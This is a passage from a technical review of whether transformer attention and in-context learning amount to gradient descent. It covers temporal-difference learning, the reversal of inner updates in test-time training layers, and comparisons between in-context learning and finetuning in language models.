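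If $G$ is the gradient step of a smooth loss, its matrix of derivatives must be symmetric, because the order of differentiation does not matter. This means that raising weight $b$ changes the update to weight $a$ by as much as raising weight $a$ changes the update to weight $b$. Conversely, if $G$ is smooth and its matrix of derivatives is symmetric at all weights, $G$ is the gradient step of some loss.

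Linear attention with constant values passes the symmetry test because its update $\sum_i v_ik_i^\top$ doesn't depend on the implicit weights, so every derivative is zero. The squared-loss update also passes. With a single output, it is $\eta\sum_i(y_i-w^\top x_i)\,x_i$, and its matrix of derivatives, $-\eta\sum_i x_ix_i^\top$, is symmetric.

### Temporal-difference learning

TD learning applies to a process that moves between states, such as positions in a game, and yields a reward $r$ at each move. The value of a state is the expected total of future rewards, where each reward is multiplied by a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 for every move of delay after the first. A state's value therefore equals the expected next reward plus $\gamma$ times the expected value of the next state.

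The method uses this relation to learn from single moves. Let $x$ be the feature vector of the current state, $x'$ that of the next state, and $w^\top x$ the estimated value. TD learning takes $r+\gamma w^\top x'$ as the target for the current state and updates the weights by

$$\Delta w=\eta\,\delta\,x,\qquad \delta=r+\gamma w^\top x'-w^\top x .$$

The TD error $\delta$ has the form of a squared-loss residual, except that its target includes one of the model's own estimates and so changes with the weights. The residual-gradient method differentiates $\tfrac12\delta^2$ in full, which gives the step $\eta\,\delta\,(x-\gamma x')$. TD learning treats the target as fixed, which drops the $\gamma x'$ term, so it is called a semi-gradient method.

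For example, suppose states 1 and 2 have features $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, so that the two weights are the two estimates. The prompt records a move from state 1 to state 2 with reward 0 and a move from state 2 back to itself with reward 1, and $\gamma=0.5$. State 2 is then worth $1+0.5+0.25+\dots=2$, and state 1 is worth half of that, 1. Adding the updates for both moves gives

$$G(w)=\eta\,(b-Aw),\qquad b=\begin{pmatrix}0\\1\end{pmatrix},\qquad A=\sum_i x_i(x_i-\gamma x_i')^\top=\begin{pmatrix}1&-0.5\\0&0.5\end{pmatrix}.$$

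The matrix of derivatives is $-\eta A$, which isn't symmetric. Raising the estimate for state 2 by 1 raises the update to state 1 by $0.5\eta$, because state 1 leads to state 2. Raising the estimate for state 1 doesn't change the update to state 2, because no recorded move leads from state 2 back to state 1.

No loss has this update as its gradient step everywhere. If one did, then with $\eta=1$, moving the weights from $(0,0)$ to $(1,0)$, $(1,1)$, $(0,1)$ and back to $(0,0)$ would change the loss by 0.5, −0.75, 0 and 0.75. These changes add up to 0.5, but they would have to add up to zero because the path ends where it began.

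*Temporal Difference Learning as Gradient Splitting* (Liu and Olshevsky, 2020) gives the same symmetry argument, crediting it to earlier work by Maei. As an exception, it cites Ollivier's (2018) proof that TD learning is, on average, true gradient descent when the process is reversible, meaning that in the long run it moves from any state to any other as often as it moves back. If the second move in the example went from state 2 to state 1, both off-diagonal entries of $A$ would be −0.5. The matrix is also symmetric when $\gamma=0$, because TD learning then reduces to fitting the rewards by squared loss.

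### Why one layer looks the same

When the weights start at zero, every estimate is zero, so the TD errors equal the rewards. The first TD step is $\eta b$, the same as linear attention with the rewards as values. The table shows how the weights in the two-state example change as four rules continue with $\eta=1$.

| Steps | Linear loss $-b^\top w$ | Squared loss with rewards as labels | TD learning | Residual gradient |
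|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| 1 | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 0.5) |
| 2 | (0, 2) | (0, 1) | (0.5, 1.5) | (0.25, 0.75) |
| 3 | (0, 3) | (0, 1) | (0.75, 1.75) | (0.375, 1) |
| Limit | None | (0, 1) | (1, 2) | (1, 2) |

After one step, TD learning gives the same result as gradient descent on either of two losses. It first differs from them at the second step, when state 1 starts to gain value from state 2.

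### A transformer that carries out TD learning

Wang, Blaser and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Can Learn Temporal Difference Methods for In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, constructed a linear transformer in which each layer takes one TD step. Each of the $n$ recorded moves occupies one token, $(x_i,\gamma x_i',r_i)$. The token for the state whose value the model should predict is $(x,0,0)$. Attention reads and writes only the last slot, which starts out holding the reward. When token $j$ attends to move $i$, the score is

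$$\alpha\,x_i^\top(\gamma x_j'-x_j),$$

where $\alpha$ is the learning rate. The layer multiplies each score by the content of slot $i$, averages over the $n$ moves and adds the result to slot $j$. If the slots contain the current TD errors, this average is the TD weight change times $\gamma x_j'-x_j$, which is exactly how much the TD error of move $j$ changes. The next layer therefore finds updated TD errors in the slots. The query token has no next state, so its slot accumulates minus the estimated value, as in von Oswald and colleagues' construction.

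In the two-state example, the slots start with the rewards 0 and 1. With $\alpha=2$, which cancels the averaging over two moves, the first layer adds 0.5 to the first slot and subtracts 0.5 from the second. Both slots then contain 0.5, the TD error of each move at the weights $(0,1)$. If the query is state 1, its predicted value is 0 after one layer and 0.5 after two, as in the table.

Wang, Blaser and colleagues tested the construction by giving a 15-layer transformer these weights by hand and running it on 300 random tasks with 5 to 10 states each. The tasks differed in their states, moves, rewards and policy (the rule for choosing actions), but the transformer's weights stayed the same. Its average error fell as the prompt included more moves, so it must have been using the prompt. This result alone doesn't show that training would produce such weights.

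A small change to the weights gives the residual-gradient method instead. The key becomes $x_i-\gamma x_i'$, so the two tokens enter the score in the same way, apart from a minus sign. This makes the combined query-key matrix symmetric, unlike the one for TD learning. The same architecture can therefore implement a rule that descends a loss or one that doesn't.

### What training finds

Wang, Blaser and colleagues then trained a three-layer linear transformer, with the same weights in each layer, on 4,000 random versions of Boyan's chain, a standard test problem. Each version had 10 states with four features, and each prompt contained 30 moves. They trained the model only to estimate values well and left every entry of the attention matrices free. Averaged over 30 runs, the learned matrices closely matched the TD construction, up to scaling, rather than the residual-gradient one. The same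 pattern appeared, with some noise, on tasks based on balancing a pole on a moving cart.

With a single layer, training found different weights, which ignore the next state. The first row of steps in the table suggests this result, since a one-layer model uses only the rewards to compute its answer, so the part of the matrix that handles next states can't affect the answer. That part also faded in the deeper layers of a three-layer model with separate weights for each layer. This is unsurprising in the last layer, because no later layer uses the updated errors.

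In-context TD learning did not appear when the transition probabilities or the features were the same in every task. A softmax version also made predictions close to those of TD learning, but its sensitivity to the query's features matched that of TD learning less closely unless the true values were linear in those features.

Wang, Blaser and colleagues trained the transformer itself by TD learning, so the outer training did not descend a loss either. This could be why the network came to use TD learning internally. *Towards Provable Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Chandra and Zhang, 2025) offers some evidence against this explanation. It proves that the TD weights are a global minimiser of two training objectives, one based on TD learning and one on Monte Carlo, a method whose targets are actual total rewards. The prompts list every state with its transition probabilities,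 and the network's predictions converge to the true values as its depth grows without limit.

This doesn't explain why training produced TD learning rather than the residual-gradient method, because with a small enough learning rate that method would also reach the true values in the same setting. Speed is a more plausible reason, since a three-layer network takes only three steps, and in the two-state example TD learning is much closer to the right answer by then. Wang, Blaser and colleagues also note that TD learning usually outperforms the simple residual-gradient method in ordinary reinforcement learning.

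Two papers from May 2026 relax some of these conditions. Xie, Chandra and colleagues (2026), in *Convergence and Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Chain of Thought*, get repeated steps from a single linear attention layer by letting it generate intermediate tokens. Each new token contains the weights after one more TD step on the same recorded moves, which would make the symmetry test easy to apply. They trained such a layer on 5,000 tasks with 16 generated steps each, and the learned matrices again had a block pattern close to the TD construction.

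*Beyond Linear Attention* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2026) constructs a softmax version, in which softmax weights determine how much each TD error contributes to each state's update. The convergence proof requires more than $(1+\gamma)/2$ of each state's attention to fall on records of that same state, which is over 95% when $\gamma=0.9$. In a trained three-layer model, the weights that form the TD error emerged only after attention had become fairly concentrated in this way. The experiment fixed some entries in advance to keep the features and rewards from being overwritten, so it is weaker evidence of spontaneous emergence than the linear experiment.

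### A fixed point without a descent

TD learning stops changing the weights when $Aw=b$, which in the example gives $w=(1,2)$, the true values. Often the features can't represent the true values exactly. The fixed point is then the set of estimates that stays the same when we compute every state's target and replace the targets with the closest values the features can represent. The projected Bellman error is the gap between the estimates and these closest values. Xie, Chandra and colleagues explain that its mean square is zero exactly at the TD fixed point.

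Under standard conditions, TD learning with linear features converges to the minimiser of the mean squared projected Bellman error, but it doesn't follow the gradient of this loss. *Stochastic Approximation with Markov Noise* (2020) lists other algorithms, such as GTD and TDC, that researchers developed from this loss. Converging to the minimiser of a loss is only a weak connection to it, because other losses, such as the squared distance to TD's fixed point, have the same minimiser.

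A fixed point may not attract the weights. Consider a case with one weight and zero rewards, where the prompt records only moves from a state with feature 1 to a state with feature 2. With $\gamma=0.9$, the TD error is $0.9\cdot2w-w=0.8w$, so each update moves a nonzero $w$ further from the fixed point at zero. The update still passes the symmetry test, because a one-by-one matrix is always symmetric, and it is a gradient step on the loss $-0.4w^2$, which has its maximum at the fixed point. Passing the test therefore doesn't make a rule sensible, and TD learning can be useful even though it fails the test.

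Liu and Olshevsky explained why TD learning usually converges. When states appear in their long-run proportions, the average TD step has the same inner product with the direction to the fixed point as half a gradient step on a certain quadratic loss. The two-state example also has such a quadratic. From zero weights, TD learning moves by $(0,1)$ and half the gradient step would be $(0.5,0.75)$, but both have an inner product of 2 with the direction to the fixed point, $(1,2)$. The quadratic explains why TD learning converges, but its formula contains the fixed point, so one could not state it as an objective in advance.

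### Is TD learning gradient-like?

A defender of the gradient view could reply that each TD step does follow a derivative, taken with the target held constant. *Target-Based Temporal Difference Learning* (2019) describes TD learning as a gradient step on the squared error towards a frozen target, which the method then updates. In the two-state example, the frozen targets start at 0 and 1, and one step reduces half the squared error from 0.5 to 0. Updating the targets to 0.5 and 1.5 then raises it to 0.25.

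Describing each step as descent on its own frozen loss is better than using the linear loss that fits any update, because we can write down the targets before seeing the step, and each frozen loss has a minimiser. It also explains why the attention values contain errors. But each frozen loss covers only one step, and no single fixed loss covers them all. The model also computes the targets partly from its own estimates, so they aren't labels from the prompt.

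The positive definite matrices of Shoji and colleagues give the defender another option. In the example, every TD step equals a fixed matrix times the negative gradient of a fixed loss:

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\-1&1.5\end{pmatrix}.$$

The left-hand matrix is positive definite, and the right-hand one contains the second derivatives of a quadratic loss with its minimum at $(1,2)$. So TD learning is natural gradient descent here, though not ordinary gradient descent. In other cases, the positive definite matrix can have to change with the weights. If three states lead to one another in a circle, the matrix $A$ has complex eigenvalues, but a positive definite matrix times a symmetric one has only real eigenvalues, so no constant positive definite matrix works.

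These distinctions affect how to interpret error signals inside language models. In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2024) studied Llama 3 70B, a model trained to predict the next token, on three simple reinforcement learning tasks. They found internal features that closely match temporal difference (TD) errors, and intervening on these features showed that they help compute the model's value estimates. This is good evidence that the model uses prediction errors, but weaker evidence about its learning rule, because the residual-gradient method computes the same errors and does descend a loss.

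## Whether trained layers depend on the sign and form of their inner loss

Researchers can alter the inner loss of a test-time training (TTT) layer, because its designer specifies the loss and the layer computes the gradient as it processes the input. An ordinary attention head has no inner loss that they could alter in this way. Experiments on TTT layers bear on three claims: that a network needs its inner updates, that the updates must go down the loss rather than up, and that they must contain a residual. These claims are separate because a network can depend heavily on its updates without needing them to have a particular sign or contain a residual.

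### How a TTT layer works

The TTT layers of Sun and colleagues contain a small inner model $f$ with weights $W$, which start from the same $W_0$ for every new sequence. The inner model is a single matrix in the version called TTT-Linear and a two-layer network in TTT-MLP. For each token $x_t$, the layer goes through four steps:

1. It computes a key $k_t=W_Kx_t$, a value $v_t=W_Vx_t$ and a query vector $q_t=W_Qx_t$, as attention does.
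2. The inner model predicts the value from the key, and the layer computes the inner loss $\lVert f(k_t;W)-v_t\rVert^2$.
3. The layer takes one gradient step on this loss, which changes $W$.
4. The updated inner model processes the query vector, and $f(q_t;W)$ is the layer's output.

Only $W$ changes while the network reads. The matrices $W_K$, $W_V$ and $W_Q$ come from ordinary training on the outer loss, which for a language model is the error in predicting the next token. Outer training differentiates through the inner updates, so it adjusts the three matrices according to how those updates affect the final prediction. Sun and colleagues also use outer training to set $W_0$ and a learning rate for each token.

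The outer training therefore chooses the targets $v_t$ of the inner loss, and a low inner loss is not useful in itself. Sun and colleagues describe the outer training as selecting one task from a family of reconstruction tasks.

Updating after every token is slow, so in practice the layer processes tokens in batches and computes all the gradients in a batch at the weights left by the previous batch. The batch size therefore determines how often the layer recomputes its residuals. For a linear inner model with squared loss, *DeltaTTT* (2026) describes two extremes: the delta rule, which computes a new residual for every token, and linear attention, which takes every gradient at zero weights.

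### Training with the inner gradient reversed

Liu, Elflein and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Training with KV Binding Is Secretly Linear Attention*, replaced gradient descent in the inner loop with gradient ascent, so that each update increased the inner loss. They trained new models from scratch with this reversed rule, so all the other parameters could adapt to it.

They used two TTT designs, LaCT and ViTTT. LaCT updates its inner model on large chunks of tokens, and they trained it both as a language model with 760 million parameters and as a smaller model that draws a scene from a new camera position. ViTTT is an image classifier that Han, Li and colleagues (2025) introduced in *ViT³*. The table also includes models in which keys replaced queries in the last step of the layer.

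| Model | Measure | Descent | Ascent | Keys in place of query vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaCT, language | Perplexity (lower is better) | 16.43 | 16.19 | 16.18 |
| LaCT, new views | PSNR, a measure of image fidelity (higher is better) | 25.94 | 25.85 | 25.95 |
| ViTTT | Accuracy, % | 79.34 | 79.61 | 79.18 |

The models that used gradient ascent did about as well as the others, although ascent consistently raised their inner loss. In a separate test on trained models, Liu and colleagues increased the number of inner steps, which lowered the inner loss but made both language modelling and image synthesis worse.

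Most researchers had thought of a TTT layer as a memory that stores key-value pairs in $W$ and retrieves them with the query vector. Liu and colleagues concluded that it is instead a learned form of linear attention, which mixes the query, key and value vectors in a way that outer training finds useful. They support this with a theorem about inner models whose last layer is linear, $f(x)=W\phi(x)$. After one gradient step on a key $k$, the output on a query vector $q$ is

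$$\big(W+e\,\phi(k)^\top\big)\,\phi'(q),$$

where $e$ is the error signal and $\phi'$ is the feature map after the same step has changed it. Ascent reverses the sign of $e$. On their account, the learned projections absorb this reversal, which explains why performance stayed the same.

The theorem is the familiar identity between a gradient step and linear attention, applied to the last layer of the inner model. It holds for any differentiable loss, so it also covers the delta rule, which revises stored pairs. The keys and values in this form differ from those of ordinary linear attention because $\phi$ and $e$ can depend on everything the layer has read so far.

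A linear attention layer can still be a memory, although it stores associations without correcting them. When the keys are orthogonal and have length one, a linear inner model returns every stored value exactly after one step on the inner-product loss, as *Double-Take* (2026) confirms.

Liu and colleagues also found that many components of these layers are unnecessary. They removed components of LaCT one at a time until only linear attention remained. Perplexity improved from 16.43 to 15.93 when the inner loop updated only the last layer of the inner model, and ended at 16.80 with linear attention. ViTTT's accuracy went from 79.34% to 79.54%. Both designs use an inner-product loss, so their error signals contained no residual even before components were removed. The results are therefore evidence against elaborate inner models and optimisers, but they do not show whether error correction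 would help.

### A symmetry between ascent and descent

The gradient of the inner-product loss is proportional to the value $v$, so ascent with $v$ is the same as descent with $-v$. A network that can learn $-W_V$ in place of $W_V$ can therefore fully compensate for a reversed inner gradient.

Hu (2026), in *Error Correction in Trained TTT Layers*, proved a version of this symmetry that doesn't change the values, so it also covers layers whose values can't simply change sign, for example because they pass through an activation function. Let the inner model be $f(x)=W_1h(x;\Theta)$, with a linear last layer $W_1$ and other inner weights $\Theta$, and let the network multiply the layer's output by a matrix $P$. Ascent from $(W_1,\Theta,P)$ then gives exactly the same outputs as descent from $(-W_1,\Theta,-P)$.

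The proof follows from the two gradients of the inner-product loss,

$$\nabla_{W_1}=-v\,h(k)^\top,\qquad \nabla_{\Theta}=-J_h^\top W_1^\top v,$$

where $J_h$ contains the derivatives of $h$ with respect to $\Theta$. The gradient for $W_1$ doesn't depend on $W_1$. If the two models start with opposite last layers and move in opposite directions, their last layers stay opposite. The gradient for $\Theta$ changes sign with $W_1$, which cancels the reversed direction, so $\Theta$ follows the same path in both models. The inner models then produce opposite outputs, and $-P$ turns one into the other.

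The result requires all inner weights to update at the same time, and the keys, values, query vectors and learning rates to be the same in both models. The last layer can't have a fixed bias, because the bias would not change sign with the rest. If a gradient changes sign, the optimiser's update must also change sign. Momentum that starts at zero meets this condition, as does dividing a gradient by its length. Hu checked the algebra numerically over 11 inner steps and found no difference between the two models' outputs.

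Where these conditions hold, equal performance after retraining can't show whether a layer stores associations. An ascent model can store $-v$ under each key and reverse the sign at the output. Its inner loss rises even if it stores $-v$ perfectly, because the loss measures the fit to $v$. Random starting weights are usually as likely to be positive as negative, and training with ascent is then the same as training with descent, apart from how the signs are labelled. Ascent and descent should therefore perform equally well whether the layer is a perfect memory or stores nothing.

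Hu largely agrees with Liu and colleagues about why the ascent models worked but disagrees about what follows from it. Hu also found that the ascent option in the ViTTT code reverses only one of the layer's two inner branches and leaves the other, a convolution branch, unchanged, so the ViTTT experiment was a partial reversal.

The symmetry doesn't show that TTT layers are memories either, since showing that would take a task that requires storage. *GradMem* (Kuratov, Kairov and colleagues, 2026) used such a task to test a related design. Its model reads a list of key-value pairs and takes a few gradient steps on memory vectors at its input to reduce its error in reconstructing the list. It must then give the value for a particular key without seeing the list again. The vectors stored more pairs than memories of the same size that a model wrote without gradient steps. Gradient steps can therefore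 write associations into a memory, but this result doesn't settle whether they do so in TTT layers, which update weights inside each layer instead of vectors at the input.

With squared loss, gradient ascent can match descent for one step but not for a series of steps. For a linear inner model starting at $W_0$, one step of ascent on the loss with target $2W_0k-v$ gives the same update as one step of descent with target $v$. Since $k$ and $v$ are both linear in the token's vector, outer training could learn a value matrix that produces this new target. The equivalence fails once the weights have changed from $W_0$. The table shows what an inner model with a single weight predicts for the key 1 when the same pair appears three times, with $W_0=0$ and a learning rate of 0.5.

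| Writes | Inner product, descent, value 3 | Inner product, ascent, value −3 | Squared loss, descent, value 3 | Squared loss, ascent, value −3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 3 | 3 | 2.25 | 3.75 |
| 3 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 2.625 | 7.125 |

Descent on squared loss halves the gap to 3 at each write, while ascent multiplies the gap to −3 by 1.5. No constant value makes the two sequences agree.

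Hu tested whether outer training can compensate for this in a small classifier. Each prompt contained 12 labelled examples from eight classes, followed by a query, and the values came from the labels. The inner loss was plain squared error with a learning rate of 0.35. After 600 outer training steps, average accuracy over three random seeds was 79.5% for the descent models and 70.4% for the ascent models, with a standard deviation of about half a point for each. The gap is direct evidence that the sign matters for squared loss even after retraining. But guessing would give 12.5%, so the ascent models also learned to use their examples. Hu used the same settings for both signs and didn't tune them, so the gap could change with more training or a smaller inner learning rate.

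### Changing the update in a finished model

Hu also intervened on two released TTT-Linear language models, which have 760 million and 1.3 billion parameters and use a squared-error inner loss, without retraining them. Hu ran them on *War and Peace*, cut into 49 windows of 2,048 tokens, resetting the inner weights to $W_0$ at the start of each window.

| Inner update | Perplexity, 760M | Perplexity, 1.3B |
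|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 12.77 | 11.34 |
| Prediction term removed | 13.15 | 11.68 |
| Prediction term removed, original size restored | 13.13 | 11.66 |
| None (weights frozen at $W_0$) | 54.18 | 50.56 |
| Gradient ascent | 2,595.69 | 1,530.27 |

Freezing the inner weights multiplied perplexity by 4.2 in the smaller model and 4.5 in the larger one, so both models depend strongly on their updates. The models have no attention layers, so the inner weights are the main way for distant tokens to influence a prediction. Freezing them would greatly increase perplexity whichever loss the updates descended.

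Freezing a finished model can also exaggerate its need for updates, because the rest of the network was trained with them. *ChangeT³* (2026) instead compares models trained with and without inner updates to detect changes between images taken from above. Those trained with updates reached an average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 80.61, compared with 78.63 for those trained without them. The gap was well outside the variation between seeds, so the updates helped, but the network could do most of the task without them. We can't infer from this how well a language model would do without updates, because predicting text may require much more information from earlier in the input.

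The very high perplexity under ascent does not contradict Liu and colleagues, because the two experiments changed different things. Hu reversed the inner gradient and changed nothing else. Even for an inner-product loss, where the symmetry holds exactly, reversing one sign without the other would send every write in the wrong direction. The result shows that the trained projections fit the rule they were trained with, but leaves open whether training could have adapted to the opposite rule.

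The same distinction explains why extra inner steps made LaCT worse. Liu and colleagues attributed this to a mismatch between training and use. With a linear inner model, the gradient of the inner-product loss is constant, so four steps on the same data are equivalent to one step with four times the learning rate, and the rest of the network receives a contribution four times as large as in training.

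Training with the extra steps removes this mismatch. Han and colleagues trained image classifiers with one, two and three passes of inner training over each image, and accuracy rose slightly, from 78.9% to 79.1% and 79.2%. With four passes, training diverged. Kuratov and colleagues found a clearer benefit: their memory vectors held more key-value pairs when the model took more gradient steps on the reconstruction loss. A lower inner loss can therefore accompany better performance, at least when the network is trained with the same number of steps it uses at test time.

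### How much the residual contributes

Removing the prediction term from the update raised perplexity by about 3% in both of Hu's models. The increase remained when Hu rescaled each token's error signal to its original size, so it didn't come merely from a change in write size. It is modest compared with the effect of freezing, but the intervention left some error correction in place because of how these models compute their loss.

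TTT-Linear doesn't compare the raw prediction $z=f(k)$ with the target. It first applies layer normalisation, which shifts the entries of $z$ to have mean zero and scales them to have a mean square of one. The model then multiplies each entry by a learned gain and adds a learned offset. At the start of training the gains are 1 and the offsets are 0. Writing $\hat z$ for the normalised prediction, $d$ for its number of entries and $v'=v-k$ for the target used in these models, the loss is then

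$$\tfrac12\lVert \hat z-v'\rVert^2=-\,v'^\top\hat z+\tfrac12\lVert v'\rVert^2+\tfrac d2 .$$

The last term is constant because normalisation fixes the length of $\hat z$, apart from the effect of a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Squared error therefore becomes an inner-product loss on a prediction of fixed length.

Hu derived the corresponding gradient. When all gains are equal and there are no offsets, the explicit prediction term cancels almost completely, so it becomes important only if training makes the gains unequal or the offsets nonzero. Training had done this in the trained models, where the length of the prediction term averaged between 0.25 and 0.32 of the length of the whole gradient, including in a TTT-MLP model Hu also measured. These ratios don't measure the term's share of the effect, because the parts of a gradient can partly cancel.

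The remaining target term also depends on the current prediction. Normalisation makes the loss insensitive to the length of $z$, so the gradient leaves out any part of the target that already points along $\hat z$. If $\hat z=(1,-1,1,-1)$, the target is $(2,-2,2,-2)$ and the gains are equal, the update is zero, whereas plain linear attention would write the whole target again. Hu's intervention kept this mechanism. The 3% degradation therefore comes from removing only the explicit prediction term, and removing all error correction could do more harm.

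The test was also limited to two models and a single novel, which the models may have seen in training. The deleted term included the learned offset as well as the prediction. The penalty was small or negative near the start of each window and generally grew later, as expected if uncorrected writes built up. But the novel contains no controlled cases in which new information contradicts old, so the test can't show whether the models were failing to revise what they had stored.

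Hu simulated revision separately, using the plain rules. A random key received an old value and then a new one, with slight noise in the key each time. At a learning rate of 1 and low noise, the delta rule's output resembled the new value far more than the old one, while the output of additive writing resembled both about equally. With smaller learning rates, the delta rule needed more repetitions to replace the old value. In the trained 760-million-parameter model, the median value of $\eta\lVert k\rVert^2$, the fraction of a residual that one plain delta-rule write would remove, ranged from only 0.0014 to 0.042 across layers. At these rates, the plain rule would need between about 16 and 500 writes to halve a residual. Normalisation changes the dynamics, so these figures aren't estimates for the trained model, but small steps could be one reason the explicit prediction term contributes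 little.

Other experiments compared inner losses after retraining. In *Modular TTT*, Tang, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained language models with 160 and 410 million parameters on 10 billion tokens. Squared error and the inner-product loss performed similarly, and both did better than absolute error and the square root of the mean squared error. Han and colleagues found a similar ranking for the main losses on images, with 79.2% accuracy for squared error, 78.9% for the inner product and 76.5% for absolute error.

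Absolute error did poorly even though it compares the prediction with the target. Han and colleagues explain that its gradient depends only on whether each entry of the prediction is too high or too low. A small change in the value therefore usually leaves the update the same, so outer training gets almost no signal about how to improve $W_V$. The inner-product loss makes no such comparison but gives outer training a clear signal. In these experiments, whether a loss helped the network learn good values seems to have mattered more than whether it contained a residual.

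This conclusion may not extend to layers that update more often. Han and colleagues took one inner step per image, using every token at once. With a linear inner model, the squared-loss residual would be $v-W_0k=(W_V-W_0W_K)x$ for every image. A layer with an inner-product loss could learn this combined matrix as its value matrix and write the same residual. Tang and colleagues updated the weights once every 256 tokens in sequences of about 2,000, so their models recomputed predictions only a few times.

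Sun and colleagues obtained a large gain by updating every 16 tokens. With plain squared loss and a linear inner model, the only effect of such a change is to recompute the residuals. Their layer also recomputes the normalisation, so the gain can't be credited to the residual alone. Even so, it is the best evidence from retrained language models that basing each write on the current state of the memory helps.

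### The sign of the values in ordinary attention

In an ordinary attention head, the value matrix $W_V$ and the output matrix $P$ affect the output only through their product $PW_V$, so flipping the sign of both leaves every output the same, with or without the softmax. If the original head descends the inner-product loss with values $v$, the head with flipped signs ascends that same loss, so one cannot determine from the outputs whether a head descends or ascends it.

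A transformer should perform as usual if all its values are multiplied by −1 before training, because training can compensate exactly. Multiplying one head's values by −1 after training would reverse that head's contribution and could greatly reduce the transformer's performance. A researcher could not infer the head's loss from either result.

More generally, for any invertible matrix $M$, replacing $W_V$ with $MW_V$ and $P$ with $PM^{-1}$ doesn't change the function a head computes, so the individual entries of a value vector have no fixed meaning. This is another reason to look for label errors in the value vector after the output matrix $P$ has been applied.

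Some relations stay the same under these changes. Flipping the sign of the values flips the sign of both $W_{\mathrm{ZSL}}$ and the implicit update, so whether the demonstrations reinforce or oppose the zero-shot output does not change. A value equal to the label minus the prediction becomes the prediction minus the label, so raising the label and raising the prediction still have opposite effects.

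## Whether values in pretrained language models carry label errors

In the small trained models that correct label errors, each input usually shares a token with its label. Pretrained language models learn from ordinary text, and in their prompts the label is a separate word after the input. Most of the evidence on whether their values contain label errors is indirect, and some of it doesn't distinguish an error from a copied label.

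### Where a decoder could compute an error

GPT-style models are decoders, so a token's vector can't depend on later tokens. Suppose a prompt contains "Review: a dull film. Sentiment: negative". The model predicts the label at the second colon, one position before the label appears, so the vector there can't contain the label. The label's own position starts with the embedding of "negative" and no prediction. Computing an error requires both the label and the prediction, so some attention head has to bring them into the same vector.

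The simplest arrangement needs three stages in successive layers. Early layers form a prediction at the colon. In a later layer, a head at the label's position attends to the colon and subtracts the embedding of the predicted label from that of the actual label. In a still later layer, a head at the end of the query attends to the label's position, where the value contains the error. The prediction must therefore be ready well before the last layer. This is plausible, since a model cut off at an intermediate layer can often predict the next token well, as Deutch, Magar and colleagues (2023) note in *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited*.

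A decoder could also correct errors even if no single value contains a label error. The last token of the query could attend to both the label and the colon, adding the label's embedding and subtracting the predicted label's. Or the value could be a plain copy of the label while the key grows with surprise, so that unexpected labels receive more attention. Behaviour that depends on surprise would therefore not prove that the values contain label errors.

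### How an error differs from a copy

Let the embedding of "positive" be 1 and that of "negative" be −1. If the model gives "positive" a probability of 0.9, the expected embedding is $0.9-0.1=0.8$. The table compares a copied label with the cross-entropy error, which is the label's embedding minus the expected embedding.

| Probability of "positive" | Copy of "positive" | Error on "positive" | Copy of "negative" | Error on "negative" |
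|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.2 | −1 | −1.8 |
| 0.99 | 1 | 0.02 | −1 | −1.98 |

The label error is close to zero when the model already expected the label, while a copy of the label is the same whatever the model expected. When the model gives the labels even odds, the error and the copy are identical, just as a label and its residual are equal when the starting weights are zero.

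Changing the label from "positive" to "negative" lowers the value by 2 in every row, whether the value is a copy of the label or an error. An experiment that only replaces correct labels with wrong ones can therefore show that a model uses labels, but not that it computes errors. Distinguishing copies from errors requires keeping the label fixed and varying how strongly the model predicted it.

Another possibility is task recognition, in which the model uses the demonstrations to identify the task, such as sentiment classification, and then relies on what it learned in pretraining. If so, how the inputs and labels are paired may hardly matter.

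### The comparison with finetuning

Dai and colleagues made the best-known attempt to connect the gradient view with real language models. They tested GPT models with 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters on six classification tasks, with up to 32 demonstrations in the prompt. For comparison, they finetuned each model on the same demonstrations, taking one step per example in the same order and updating only the matrices that produce keys and values.

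| Measure | GPT 1.3B | GPT 2.7B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of finetuning's corrections that in-context learning also got right | 85.6% | 89.4% |
| Cosine similarity between the two changes in attention output | 0.19 | 0.23 |
| The same similarity with random changes | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Similarity of attention scores, before and after finetuning | 0.34, 0.44 | 0.36, 0.43 |
| Rank correlation of attention to the demonstrations | 0.19 | 0.21 |

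The high percentages in the first row cover the queries that the model got wrong without demonstrations and right after finetuning. In-context learning was much more accurate than finetuning on most tasks, and a very accurate method will reproduce most of a weaker method's successes even if the two work differently. With the smaller model on the SST-2 film reviews, in-context learning labelled 92.7% of all reviews correctly, compared with 73.9% for finetuning. It got 91.8% of finetuning's corrections right, slightly less than its overall accuracy. A fairer baseline would be its accuracy on the other queries that the model had got wrong without demonstrations.

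The comparison also can't identify the implicit loss, because Dai and colleagues chose the loss for finetuning. They used the causal language modelling loss, which penalises errors on every token of a formatted demonstration, including the words of the review. A high similarity would show that the prompt changes the model in roughly the same direction as a step on this loss. To find the best match, they would have had to finetune with several losses, and even then they couldn't distinguish between some losses because they give the same first step.

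Dai and colleagues also listed four properties that in-context learning and finetuning share. One is that both perform gradient descent, which restates their algebraic rewriting. The other three are that both use the same examples, use them in the same order, and act through attention keys and values, all of which follow from how they set up finetuning. The similarity scores are less circular because the algebra doesn't guarantee them. But the prompt and finetuning both improved accuracy on every task, so we should expect some resemblance whatever the mechanism.

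As a further test, Dai and colleagues added momentum to attention. In gradient descent, momentum carries part of earlier gradients into later steps. Their version added a sum of past values, weighted towards the most recent, to the usual softmax output. In language models with 350 million parameters, this improved average accuracy on six in-context tasks from 51.9% to 54.7%. But the added sum leaves out the keys, so it gives every query vector the same mixture of recent values and doesn't change the implicit weights. The improvement could therefore come from more emphasis on recent tokens, which Dai and colleagues describe as helpful for language modelling.

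### How much of the similarity survives

Deutch and colleagues repeated the comparison and found a flaw in how Dai and colleagues measured changes in attention output. The measure scales each output to length one before subtracting the zero-shot output, which can make unrelated changes look similar.

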